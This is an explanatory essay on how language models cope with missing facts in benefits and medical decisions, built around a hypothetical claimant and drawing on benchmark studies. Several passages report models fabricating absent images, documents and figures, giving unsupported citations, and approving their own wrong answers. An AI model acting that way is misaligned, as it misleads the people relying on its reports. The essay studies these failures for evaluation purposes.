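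Which model an office should prefer depends on how much an error costs. The net score subtracts one point per wrong answer, the penalty L = 1 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. At L = 9, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than answering nothing. A model with 50 percent accuracy and a 4 percent hallucination rate would score 50 − 9 × 2 = 32. The two would tie at a penalty of about 3. (Fable 5.2 might guess less if it were told about the higher penalty, so −29 is a pessimistic figure.)

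A 4 percent rate is still good evidence of restraint, since in 2025 Jackson and colleagues considered Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26 percent low. But the result applies only to short questions asked with explicit permission to abstain. An office that tells a model to "work out the claim and state the result" hasn't given that permission. The benchmark also contains nothing like Ms Lind's missing pay slip.

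### Long answers with citations

Lawyers and doctors seldom ask for a single number, so Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations in *HalluHard*. They prepared 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim.

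For the first three subjects, a judge model picked out individual claims, looked up the cited sources and read them in full, including PDFs. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or did not support the claim. For programming it checked whole answers for invented packages and functions. The best two models had these rates, in percent:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | with web search | GPT-5.2, thinking | with web search |
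|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

These hallucination rates include true sentences whose citations don't support them, so they aren't rates of false statements. Models without web search had to cite from memory. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, the judge agreed with two human annotators 88 percent of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. Both models are about a year old. The numbers still matter to a medical office, because a reader who trusts an unsupported citation is misled even if the sentence is true.

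Web search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent. Search was less effective at making the models report sources correctly. Even with it, 29.5 percent of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6 percent of GPT-5.2's went beyond what the cited source supported. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

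Outside programming, models also hallucinated more in later turns, and 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared. A caseworker who asks a follow-up question to check an answer may get the same mistake again, because the model's earlier text is part of the input for its next reply.

Fan and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment on when models abstain. They asked short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure, such as a painting in a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that the training data contains nothing about an invented title but just enough about an obscure one to make a guess worthwhile. For example, if a council tests a model before buying it, the model may answer "I don't know"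 about a made-up benefit rule but still guess about a real rule that appears only in the council's minutes.

### The same easy question, repeated

*Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, tests whether models get easy things right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts, 544 in all. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The first prompt of each family had to be simple for people, and at least one of five leading models had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

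The top five of the 18 models tested got 96 to 98 percent of prompts right on a single attempt. Given several attempts at each family of related prompts, they succeeded at least once in every family. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts, the five averaged 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The least consistent of the 18 scored 80 points lower when it had to succeed consistently than when one success per family was enough.

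Arithmetic explains much of the drop. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will get four attempts in a row right with a probability of 0.97⁴, or 88.5 percent. The test probably overstates how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, since Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had already answered wrongly. Their finding about images is more worrying for a benefits office, because claimants often send photographs of their pay slips. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with these than with text.

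Repeating a question is an easy check because it doesn't require knowing the answer. If two runs give Ms Lind different average incomes, at least one is wrong. An office can also vary the wording. One test in the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis checks whether a model's decision stays the same when its options are moved or reworded, or when the question is negated. A model that answers yes to both "Does she qualify?" and "Is she disqualified?" has contradicted itself. Consistent answers are only weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that applies the common rule to farm earnings on every run will get Ms Lind's income wrong every time.

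### Recent rules and small jurisdictions

Current models are better at reasoning than at recalling facts. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on the reasoning half, but 58 and 50 percent respectively on the knowledge half. A model that reasons better still can't deduce what a particular council decided in a particular year. Models also lack some kinds of facts more often than others.

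Rules that have changed recently are one weak point. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed.

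It is hard for a model to recognize that a rule is outdated, because the training data may contain years of pages from when the rule was correct and only a handful that state the new one. AA-Omniscience hardly tested for this at first. Jackson and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of their original 6,000 questions concerned facts that first became available in 2025, the year of the test. That is fewer than 120 questions, or under three per topic, which is too few to show whether a model keeps up with changes in, say, tax law.

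Full Fact also found that several chatbots presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, although England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules on many matters. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with Ms Lind's council. Twenty-two questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but the daily repetition makes it unlikely that the errors were one-off slips.

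### Languages, diseases and groups

Language affects both what a model has read and how well anyone has tested it. In the multi-model study of rare facts described earlier, the share of facts a model lacked varied by language. Training a model specifically for a language may not reduce guessing much. *PerHalluEval* (Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Persian, found no significant difference in hallucination between models trained specifically for Persian and others. Results may differ for other languages.

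The best-known scores don't show whether a model that abstains properly in English guesses in other languages, such as Yoruba. Artificial Analysis describes its main index, which includes AA-Omniscience, as an English-language suite. Its separate multilingual index covers 16 languages, including Yoruba and Burmese, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each. That index measures only how many answers are right, and blind guessing among the four options scores 25 percent.

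The argument about facts that appear only once in the training data suggests that models will also have trouble with rare diseases. Thousands of textbooks and web pages cover a common illness, while a very rare one may have only a few case reports. The same reasoning applies to facts about groups that few people have written about, such as how a drug affects patients excluded from its trials. That knowledge may not exist anywhere, in which case a larger model or a better search won't find it. These are inferences, and the benchmarks described here don't test them. AA-Omniscience, for example, reports results by subject, so its health score doesn't separate common conditions from rare ones.

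### How an average hides the errors, and who bears them

About 84 percent of the UK's population lives in England. Suppose a chatbot always gives England's rules, and people in all four nations use it equally often. On a question where the other three nations differ from England, it is right for 84 users in 100 and wrong for the other 16. If the rules differ on one question in ten, and the chatbot makes no other mistakes, its overall accuracy is 98.4 percent. All of its errors affect users in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, who get a wrong answer to one question in ten. A buyer who sees only the overall figure can't tell that the errors are concentrated there. If the chatbot also made ordinary mistakes, an update that removed them would raise its overall accuracy without correcting its answers where the rules differ.

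The errors would also keep affecting the same people. Caseworkers misremember rules too, but they make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may know the correct rule. A model that lacks the farm-work rule can make the same mistake for every fruit picker in the district, and a second vendor's model will probably lack the rule as well. Ms Lind can object only if she knows that the rule exists. Someone who gains from the error has no reason to object, and may have to repay the money once the council finds out. A random sample of the council's decisions will contain few such cases, so an auditor has to search for them specifically.

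## What models do when the case file is incomplete

A model that knew every council's rules still wouldn't know what the hospital paid Ms Lind in October. Tests of general knowledge don't measure how models handle such gaps in a case file, because the test questions are complete. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can write a patient's record, leave out a fact and compare the model's answer with the right one.

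Some missing facts make no difference to the decision, so counting how often a model abstains isn't enough. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates incomplete records that still contain enough information to answer the question from those that don't.

### When a missing fact matters

Doctors use points systems for many routine judgements. The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

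When an item is unknown, the doctor can work out two totals. The lowest possible score, S_min, assumes that every unknown item adds as few points as it can, and the highest, S_max, assumes that each adds as many as it can. With a threshold T, there are three possibilities:

- If S_min ≥ T, the patient meets the criterion whatever the missing facts are.
- If S_max < T, the patient doesn't meet it, whatever they are.
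- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the record can't settle the question.

A man of 70 has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and his record is missing whether he has had a stroke. He scores 1 if he hasn't and 3 if he has. The threshold for high risk is 2, so somebody has to ask him. If he also had diabetes, he would score 2 or 4 and be at high risk either way.

The same test works for Ms Lind. Under the council's rule, only her hospital pay counts, and her August and September slips add up to $2,660. To qualify, she must average less than $1,400 a month, or less than $4,200 over the three months, so the hospital must have paid her less than $1,540 in October. Her file doesn't show whether it did, but a letter from the hospital confirming that she worked no overtime and earned at most $1,500 would settle the claim as well as the October slip would. If her first two slips had totaled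 $4,200 or more, the council could have refused her without seeing the third.

### Eight models and sixteen scores

Watanabe and colleagues chose 16 scoring systems from medical guidelines, including CHADS₂, the Apgar score for newborns and scores for pneumonia and sepsis. A physician with ten years of experience wrote and checked 94 short cases. Of these, 32 were complete, 30 were incomplete but determinable, and 32 were undeterminable. Each model first had to explain every scoring system, and the researchers tested it only on those it explained correctly, so that its errors wouldn't come from not knowing the rules. OpenAI's o3-pro explained all 16 correctly, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick explained 11.

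The models had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". A basic prompt asked only for the verdict, and a second added an instruction to think step by step. A third, cautious prompt also told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure, and warned that the user would go to prison over mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under the basic and cautious prompts.

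| Model | Complete, basic | Determinable, basic | Undeterminable, basic | Determinable, cautious | Undeterminable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 85 | 11 | 85 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 100 | 97 | 34 | 97 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 82 | 57 | 86 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 100 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 93 | 57 | 93 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 81 | 64 | 62 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 89 | 32 | 89 | 43 |
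| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 80 | 62 | 72 | 69 |

Every model did well on complete cases and much worse when the record had too little information to settle the question. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop under the basic prompt, from 93 percent accuracy on complete cases to 11 percent (3 of 28) on undeterminable ones. Asking it to think step by step raised the latter figure to 57 percent, and the threat of prison did not raise it further.

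With the step-by-step prompt, the eight models made 125 errors. In 102 of these, the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item and reached a verdict on that basis. In another 18 it treated the gap itself as decisive, either abstaining when the known facts were enough or choosing the more severe result as a precaution. (Watanabe and colleagues put the number of responses at 333, but their counts for the individual models add up to 666, so the error rate was 19 percent.)

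Gemini 3 Pro made such an assumption about a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis. It was asked whether his case counted as severe, which requires at least 3 of 8 possible points. His record covered four of the eight items, and none was abnormal enough to score a point. Gemini listed the four missing blood tests and noted that at least three would have to be abnormal for a severe score. It then answered "Not met" because the other results were reassuring, which made that outcome likely but didn't rule out a severe score. His score could have been anywhere from 0 to 4, so the correct answer was "Unable to determine".

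A reader who saw Gemini's reasoning could have caught this. But with the basic prompt, 56 of the 155 wrong answers across all models came with no reasoning. Asking a model to check its own answer didn't help either. In a separate session, the researchers showed o3-pro its 32 answers to the undeterminable cases. It approved all of them, although only 11 were right.

Doctors might make some of these errors too. They often leave normal findings out of their notes, so a reader might reasonably take silence about diabetes to mean that the patient doesn't have it. This doesn't justify the error in the pancreatitis case, because a blood test missing from the record may never have been done. Watanabe and colleagues didn't test any doctors, arguing that the task follows fixed rules and people could in theory score 100 percent.

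### Deciding too soon and abstaining needlessly

A model that abstains whenever anything is missing could prevent premature decisions, but it would also make some people wait unnecessarily. GPT-5.2 made this mistake with a newborn's Apgar score, answering "Unable to determine" because one of the five items, muscle tone, was missing. The other four items already added up to 7 points, which is in the normal range, and muscle tone could only add to the total.

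Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, those that did better on undeterminable cases tended to do worse on determinable ones (a correlation of −0.45). Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that reducing premature judgements "inevitably increases unnecessary abstention" is stronger than their results support. Compared with the basic prompt, the cautious prompt improved all eight models on undeterminable cases, while accuracy on determinable cases stayed the same for five models, rose for GPT-4o and fell only for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3 Pro got every determinable case right under all three prompts. The correlation therefore seems to reflect differences between models more than an unavoidable effect of caution. With only 21 to 32 cases of each type per model, small differences could also be due to chance.

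Once each item in the record is labelled "present", "absent" or "unknown", an ordinary program can calculate S_min and S_max without error. But if a language model assigns the labels, the office has to check that the model doesn't mark unmentioned items as absent, since the program would then treat an incomplete file as complete.

### Sparse patient histories

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated consultations about headache and facial pain, covering 33 diagnoses. They fixed the facts of each case in advance, and a language model turned them into a patient's replies to a scripted doctor. The doctor asked between 20 and 100 percent of the relevant questions, depending on the transcript. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini then read the transcripts, listed the possible diagnoses and recommended what to do.

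With full histories, GPT-5.2's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 97.5 percent of the time. For brain scans and lumbar punctures (which sample the fluid around the spinal cord), the models could answer that it was inappropriate to decide from the current information. GPT-5.2 gave this answer in 5.2 percent of decisions when the history was complete and in only 13.8 percent when four-fifths of it was missing. For GPT-5-mini, the figure rose from 3.5 to 7.2 percent. GPT-5.2's list averaged just over five diagnoses with both full and sparse histories.

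The models also had to say how soon the patient should see a doctor. Auger and Scott classed routine follow-up or self-care as unsafe advice for an emergency such as meningitis or bleeding around the brain. GPT-5.2 gave such advice in 7.0 percent of emergencies with full histories and 42.9 percent with the sparsest ones. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 9.3 to 54.8 percent.

These percentages call for caution. The question about follow-up had no "cannot decide" option, and no clinicians took the same test. Every transcript ended with a normal neurological examination, which is reassuring when there is little other information. Each level had only about 40 emergencies, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 42.9 percent figure runs from 28.6 to 57.1. The abstract reports that the models advised against 100 percent of lumbar punctures for bleeding around the brain, but that figure comes from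 the sparsest transcripts and appears to rest on two or three patients. Still, the rise in unsafe advice is too large to be chance, and it occurred in both models.

Auger and Scott think the models took a lack of evidence for a disease to mean that the patient didn't have it. The models may also have relied on how common each condition is. Most headaches are harmless, but the researchers deliberately made rare emergencies as frequent as migraine in their test, so a model that favors common conditions will look worse there than it would with ordinary patients.

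Going by what is likely is still a poor way to decide who needs urgent care, because the two possible mistakes differ so much in cost. If *p* is the chance of an emergency, sending the patient to hospital is the better choice when

*p* > C_visit / (C_visit + C_miss),

where C_visit is the harm of a needless visit and C_miss the harm of a missed emergency. If a missed emergency is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1 percent. A patient who is 95 percent likely to have a tension headache should then go to hospital if the other 5 percent is a bleed.

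*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that models aren't ready to assess patients without a clinician. It says that a doctor with a sparse history considers more diagnoses, orders tests more readily and asks for the missing information. It also warns against sending everyone to hospital, which crowds emergency departments and leads to further unnecessary tests. That warning doesn't depend on Auger and Scott, but the paper's main figures on sparse histories come from them, so those figures aren't independent evidence.

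### Missing answers and missing images

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) removed the right answer instead of a fact. It took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose the new option for 38.2 percent of the questions and GPT-5 for 19.2 percent. However, GPT-5 was less sure of its wrong answers, giving one with more than 80 percent confidence on 18.6 percent of the questions, compared with 42.8 percent for GPT-4o.

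This result is weak evidence about case gaps, because the questions were complete. A model that knew the right answer but couldn't find it on the list had no accurate option to choose, since the question gave enough information to answer it. The result is more relevant to forms. If a council's drop-down menu for "type of income" has no entry for seasonal farm work, a model filling in the form may well choose the nearest entry without mentioning the problem.

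In another experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the options the same and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. The models' confidence barely changed, which the researchers regard as a failure. But they hadn't removed anything, and accuracy barely changed either, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which an entire input was missing. OpenAI deleted the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often models gave answers it classed as deceptive. The rate was 87 percent for o3 and 9 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are unanswerable or leave out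 something essential. GPT-5 abstained on 53 percent of the questions where it should have, compared with 44 percent for o3.

Other researchers found that models often invented missing input even after that training. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about missing images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent images more than 60 percent of the time. Adding the kind of instructions testers commonly use raised the rate to between 90 and 100 percent for most models. The questions differed from OpenAI's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that training a model to report one kind of missing input doesn't reliably carry over to others. Models can also invent the contents of missing documents. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu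 and You (2025) give an example in which GPT-4o summarised an article that nobody had supplied.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from nonexistent medical images, 200 times for each of five types. It named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result, and heart attacks and skin cancer were among its most common diagnoses. The other models had erred towards harmless conditions when given sparse headache histories. A likely reason is that models fill gaps with whatever usually appears in similar text. Medical images discussed in print mostly show disease, while most headaches that people write about are harmless. If so, an office can't correct for gap-filling by assuming the errors always go in the same direction.

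A correct answer is also poor evidence that a model used the file. On six standard tests of image understanding, four models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual scores on average when researchers withheld the images, because the wording of the questions revealed so much about the answers. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image. A council could do the same with pay slips. If the model reports the same October income after staff remove the October slip, the figure didn't come from that slip.

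All of these results come from models released by the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling common gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer could change the result. This behavior is close to the determinability test, but OpenAI's description is not a measured error rate. The approach also depends on the model correctly judging whether an answer could change the result, which Gemini 3 Pro failed to do for the pancreatitis patient.

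### When assuming a likely value is sound

Statisticians routinely assume values for missing data. They call this imputation, and Watanabe and colleagues use the same word for the models' commonest error. Suppose that Ms Lind's council wants to forecast its spending on hardship payments, but 1,000 applicants' files lack an October pay slip. In a method called multiple imputation, an analyst fills each gap with a figure drawn at random from the range that similar, complete files suggest. The analyst repeats this to create *m* versions of the data, often 20 or more, and makes a forecast from each. If W is the average variance of the individual forecasts and B is the variance between them, the variance of the combined forecast is

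W + (1 + 1/*m*)B.

The second part is the uncertainty from the missing slips, which the analyst reports with the forecast. The method usually assumes that applicants with missing slips earned about as much as similar applicants whose slips are on file. If the hospital issues slips late to staff who worked overtime, that assumption is wrong, which makes the forecast wrong.

Even a good forecast for a group doesn't show which applicants qualify. Suppose all 1,000 applicants had the same August and September pay as Ms Lind, and their October pay follows a bell curve around $1,330 with a standard deviation of $200. About 85 percent of them earned less than $1,540 and qualify. The council can budget for 850 payments and will rarely be off by more than 25. But if it assumes that each person earned $1,330, it will pay all 1,000, including about 150 who don't qualify.

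The models that filled gaps in ClinDet-Bench chose one value for one patient and gave verdicts that did not account for the chance that the value was wrong. They did none of the things that make imputation sound.

An assumption about an individual is safe when no possible value of the missing fact would change the result. It can be legitimate when the law supplies it, as with the British presumption about abandoned babies. When a decision can't wait for the missing fact, the decision-maker should consider how much harm each possible mistake would do as well as which value is most likely. If Ms Lind can't buy food while she waits for her slip, and the council's rules allow it, the council could pay her provisionally, record that it assumed October pay below $1,540, and tell her that she may have to repay the money. If the slip shows $1,700, she and the council will know which figure to correct.

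## Making a model ask, decline or hand over the case

To get Ms Lind's October slip, the council has to send a letter and wait a few days. If it decides without the slip, it risks refusing her wrongly. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out a rule for this kind of choice in pattern recognition, where a machine sorts inputs into classes and may reject an input instead of classifying it. Researchers now apply the same rule to language models.

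### What an error costs and what a deferral costs

Let *p* be the chance that the model's decision is right, H the harm from a wrong decision and D the cost of deferring. Letting the model decide has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)H. The office should therefore allow it only if

(1 − *p*)H < D, which means *p* > 1 − D/H.

Suppose a wrong refusal does $10,000 worth of harm, and a caseworker needs $200 worth of time to gather the missing facts. The model must then be more than 98 percent likely to be right. At 97 percent the expected harm is $300, so deferring is cheaper. (An exam would set the same threshold with a penalty of 49 points per wrong answer.)

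In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive this threshold for language models and prove that a consistent bias in the estimate of *p*, in either direction, raises the expected cost. If a model reports 98 percent when the true figure is 95 percent, the office accepts $500 of expected harm to save $200 of work. Such a bias is hard to detect. In a test of 100 cases, a model that is right 95 percent of the time will make two errors or fewer about one time in eight, and could then be mistaken for a model that is right 98 percent of the time.

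The costs are a matter of judgement. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, based the cost of human review on reviewers' time and wages, and the cost of errors on the revenue lost when customers leave. Both are costs to the company. A council that counted only its own costs would leave out the harm a wrong refusal does to Ms Lind, and would set the threshold too low.

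Refusing and paying a claim may also need different thresholds. If a wrong payment costs only $1,000, the model needs 98 percent confidence to refuse a claim but 80 percent to pay it. The rule assumes that caseworkers decide deferred cases correctly. If they get 1 percent wrong, a deferral costs $300 on average, and the threshold for refusing falls to 97 percent.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

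The simplest way to estimate *p* is to prompt the model for a confidence score. A developer who can see the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text can use those instead. Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also train a small program, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether an answer is right.

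*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared several of these scores on eight sets of questions and extraction tasks, using open models. It measured how often a good output scored higher than a bad one, where chance is 50 percent. A score based on agreement between repeated answers ranked the good output higher 60 to 82 percent of the time. A score based on text probabilities did so only 49 to 62 percent of the time on seven of the sets, although it did best on the eighth, which involved filling in structured records. Even the best of these scores is a weak basis for a 98 percent threshold.

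Agreement between runs is least useful when the model hasn't detected a gap, because it can make the same mistake every time, as with the farm-work rule. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a widely memorised misconception, which a model can state both consistently and confidently. A model can also invent the same figure for Ms Lind's October pay on every run.

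*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a gate that blocked answers if they varied too much between runs or rewordings, or overlapped too little with the supplied text. On ten questions where two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o consistently answered from one source, and the gate let seven of the answers through. Instructing the model to abstain when evidence was insufficient made it abstain on all ten, but it also declined one of ten answerable questions. These are tiny samples from an old model, but a gate that measures stability can't catch a mistake the model makes consistently.

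### Leaving the choice to the model

An office could skip the calculation and let the model decide when to hand over a case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions, including loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for such cases. The model then predicted the outcome and either acted on its prediction or escalated the case to a person.

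The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases. The estimate was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models were so cautious that their estimates exceeded 100 percent. Neither size nor model family predicted the result, so an office that changes models may unintentionally change how many claims reach its staff.

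Telling a model how bad an error is compared with an escalation helped, mainly when the model could also reason at length. If an error is four times as bad, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75 percent. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65 percent of cases at first, and in 87 percent once it was told this ratio and had more room to reason. The same two changes raised Qwen3.5-9B from 62 to 79 percent, but neither helped it much alone.

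The researchers then trained the Qwen model to write out the cost calculation, and it made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of task left out of the training. It had learned to apply the cost rule, but not to detect that a number was missing. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 percent.

### How many cases an office must hold back

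A stricter threshold reduces errors by leaving more cases undecided. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off with two standard measures: coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In the paper's example, one model answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of them right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The second model might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5 percent it was surest about, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed.

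There is also a minimum number of cases to hold back, however good the confidence score. Suppose a model would get 24 of 100 cases wrong and the office tolerates errors in 10 percent of its answers. A perfect score would hold back only wrong answers, and would have to hold back 15.6 of them, leaving 8.4 errors among 84.4 answers. In general, if μ is the model's error rate without abstaining and α is the target, the share held back must be at least

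(μ − α) / (1 − α).

For a target of 2 percent, the same model would have to hold back at least 22.4 percent of its answers. In practice, using real scores to decide what to hold back also catches correct answers. In Kotte's tests, simple confidence thresholds reached low error rates only by abstaining on 85 to 87 percent of inputs. Before it buys anything, an office can estimate μ from a sample of past cases and judge whether the remaining savings are worthwhile.

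### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version.

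Suppose the council has 99 past claims whose correct results it knows. It scores each claim as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct result, so a high score means the model did badly. It then finds the 90th lowest score, say 0.70. For a new claim, it keeps every result with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30 percent. If the model gives "qualifies" 62 percent and "doesn't qualify" 38 percent, the council keeps both results and a caseworker takes over. If the split is 85 to 15, it keeps only "qualifies".

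The method works because a new claim from the same pool is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. The new claim therefore has a 90 percent chance of landing among the lowest 90.

The guarantee covers all claims together, so the error rate can be higher among those the model settles with a single result. Suppose that of 100 claims, 50 get a set with both possible results, which must include the right one, and 50 get a single result, of which 10 are wrong. The sets contain the right answer for 90 of the 100 claims, as guaranteed, but 20 percent of the single results are wrong. Conformal risk control, the method Kotte studied, instead sets a confidence threshold that limits the error rate among the answers given. This guarantee is more useful to an office but harder to obtain. At targets of up to 20 percent error, the best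 version of the method could certify only 80 of the 716 combinations of model, task, score and target that Kotte tried.

Both guarantees are averages over similar cases. A council could meet its target overall while getting most fruit pickers' claims wrong.

They also weaken when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Lin and colleagues calibrated 16 models on one exam subject and tested them on another, repeating this for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model fell well below the 90 percent target on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones helped, but this required a batch of the new questions in advance. It also produced larger sets, which would send more claims to staff.

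A conformal guarantee can fail even when the cases stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the models and the type of question the same and changed only the precision of the models' numbers and the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. On one hard benchmark, the sets contained the right answer 90.2 percent of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration. When the settings didn't match, the sets contained it 63.9 percent of the time on average and 50.8 percent in the worst case. Other combinations did little harm. A provider may change such settings to save memory or computing time, so a council that relies on a conformal guarantee needs a contract that requires notice of changes.

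Kotte's method missed its 10 percent error target in 14 of 16 transfers to a new dataset, and adjusting the threshold along the way didn't fix this. A monitor that was given the correct answer to every case, including those it had declined, stayed within the target in all 16 transfers by abstaining whenever it couldn't certify its answers. A benefits office usually learns the correct answer only for the cases the model defers, which staff work out themselves. To maintain a guarantee, the office would also have to check a sample of the cases the model decided.

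A missing pay slip can break the guarantee in the same way. If the council calibrates the method on complete files and then runs it on incomplete ones, the new cases no longer come from the same pool as the calibration cases. Calibrating on incomplete files restores the guarantee, but the method may then approve a guess because such guesses are usually right. A cost rule has the same weakness. If 99 percent of claimants with two slips like Ms Lind's qualified, the rule would let the model decide without the third slip.

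### The Colorado unemployment study

Afane and colleagues wanted a model to check whether the file was sufficient before making a decision. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits, with access to the guide that Colorado's labor department uses to train its adjudicators. For 139 of these, they took a complete scenario and removed one to four facts that the law requires. One scenario concerns a worker dismissed for using a controlled substance at work. The law sets five requirements for that situation, and the incomplete version addresses only four.

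Every system received the same statutes, regulations and guidance along with the question, so a lack of legal knowledge could not explain a premature decision. The standard prompt asked for a clear determination. A stronger prompt told the models not to assume unstated facts, to check each statutory requirement and, if critical information was missing, to answer "Inconclusive" and list it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

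| System | Complete, standard prompt | Incomplete, standard prompt | Complete, stronger prompt | Incomplete, stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | not tested | not tested |

With the standard prompt, the four systems averaged 15 percent on incomplete cases. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139, although none of those files contained a disqualifying fact. Cases with one missing fact were the hardest, since they look most like complete ones. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents, each recognised 7 percent of them. The prompt was partly responsible, because it pressed for a determination and never mentioned that "inconclusive" was an option, but a hurried official might well write a similar one.

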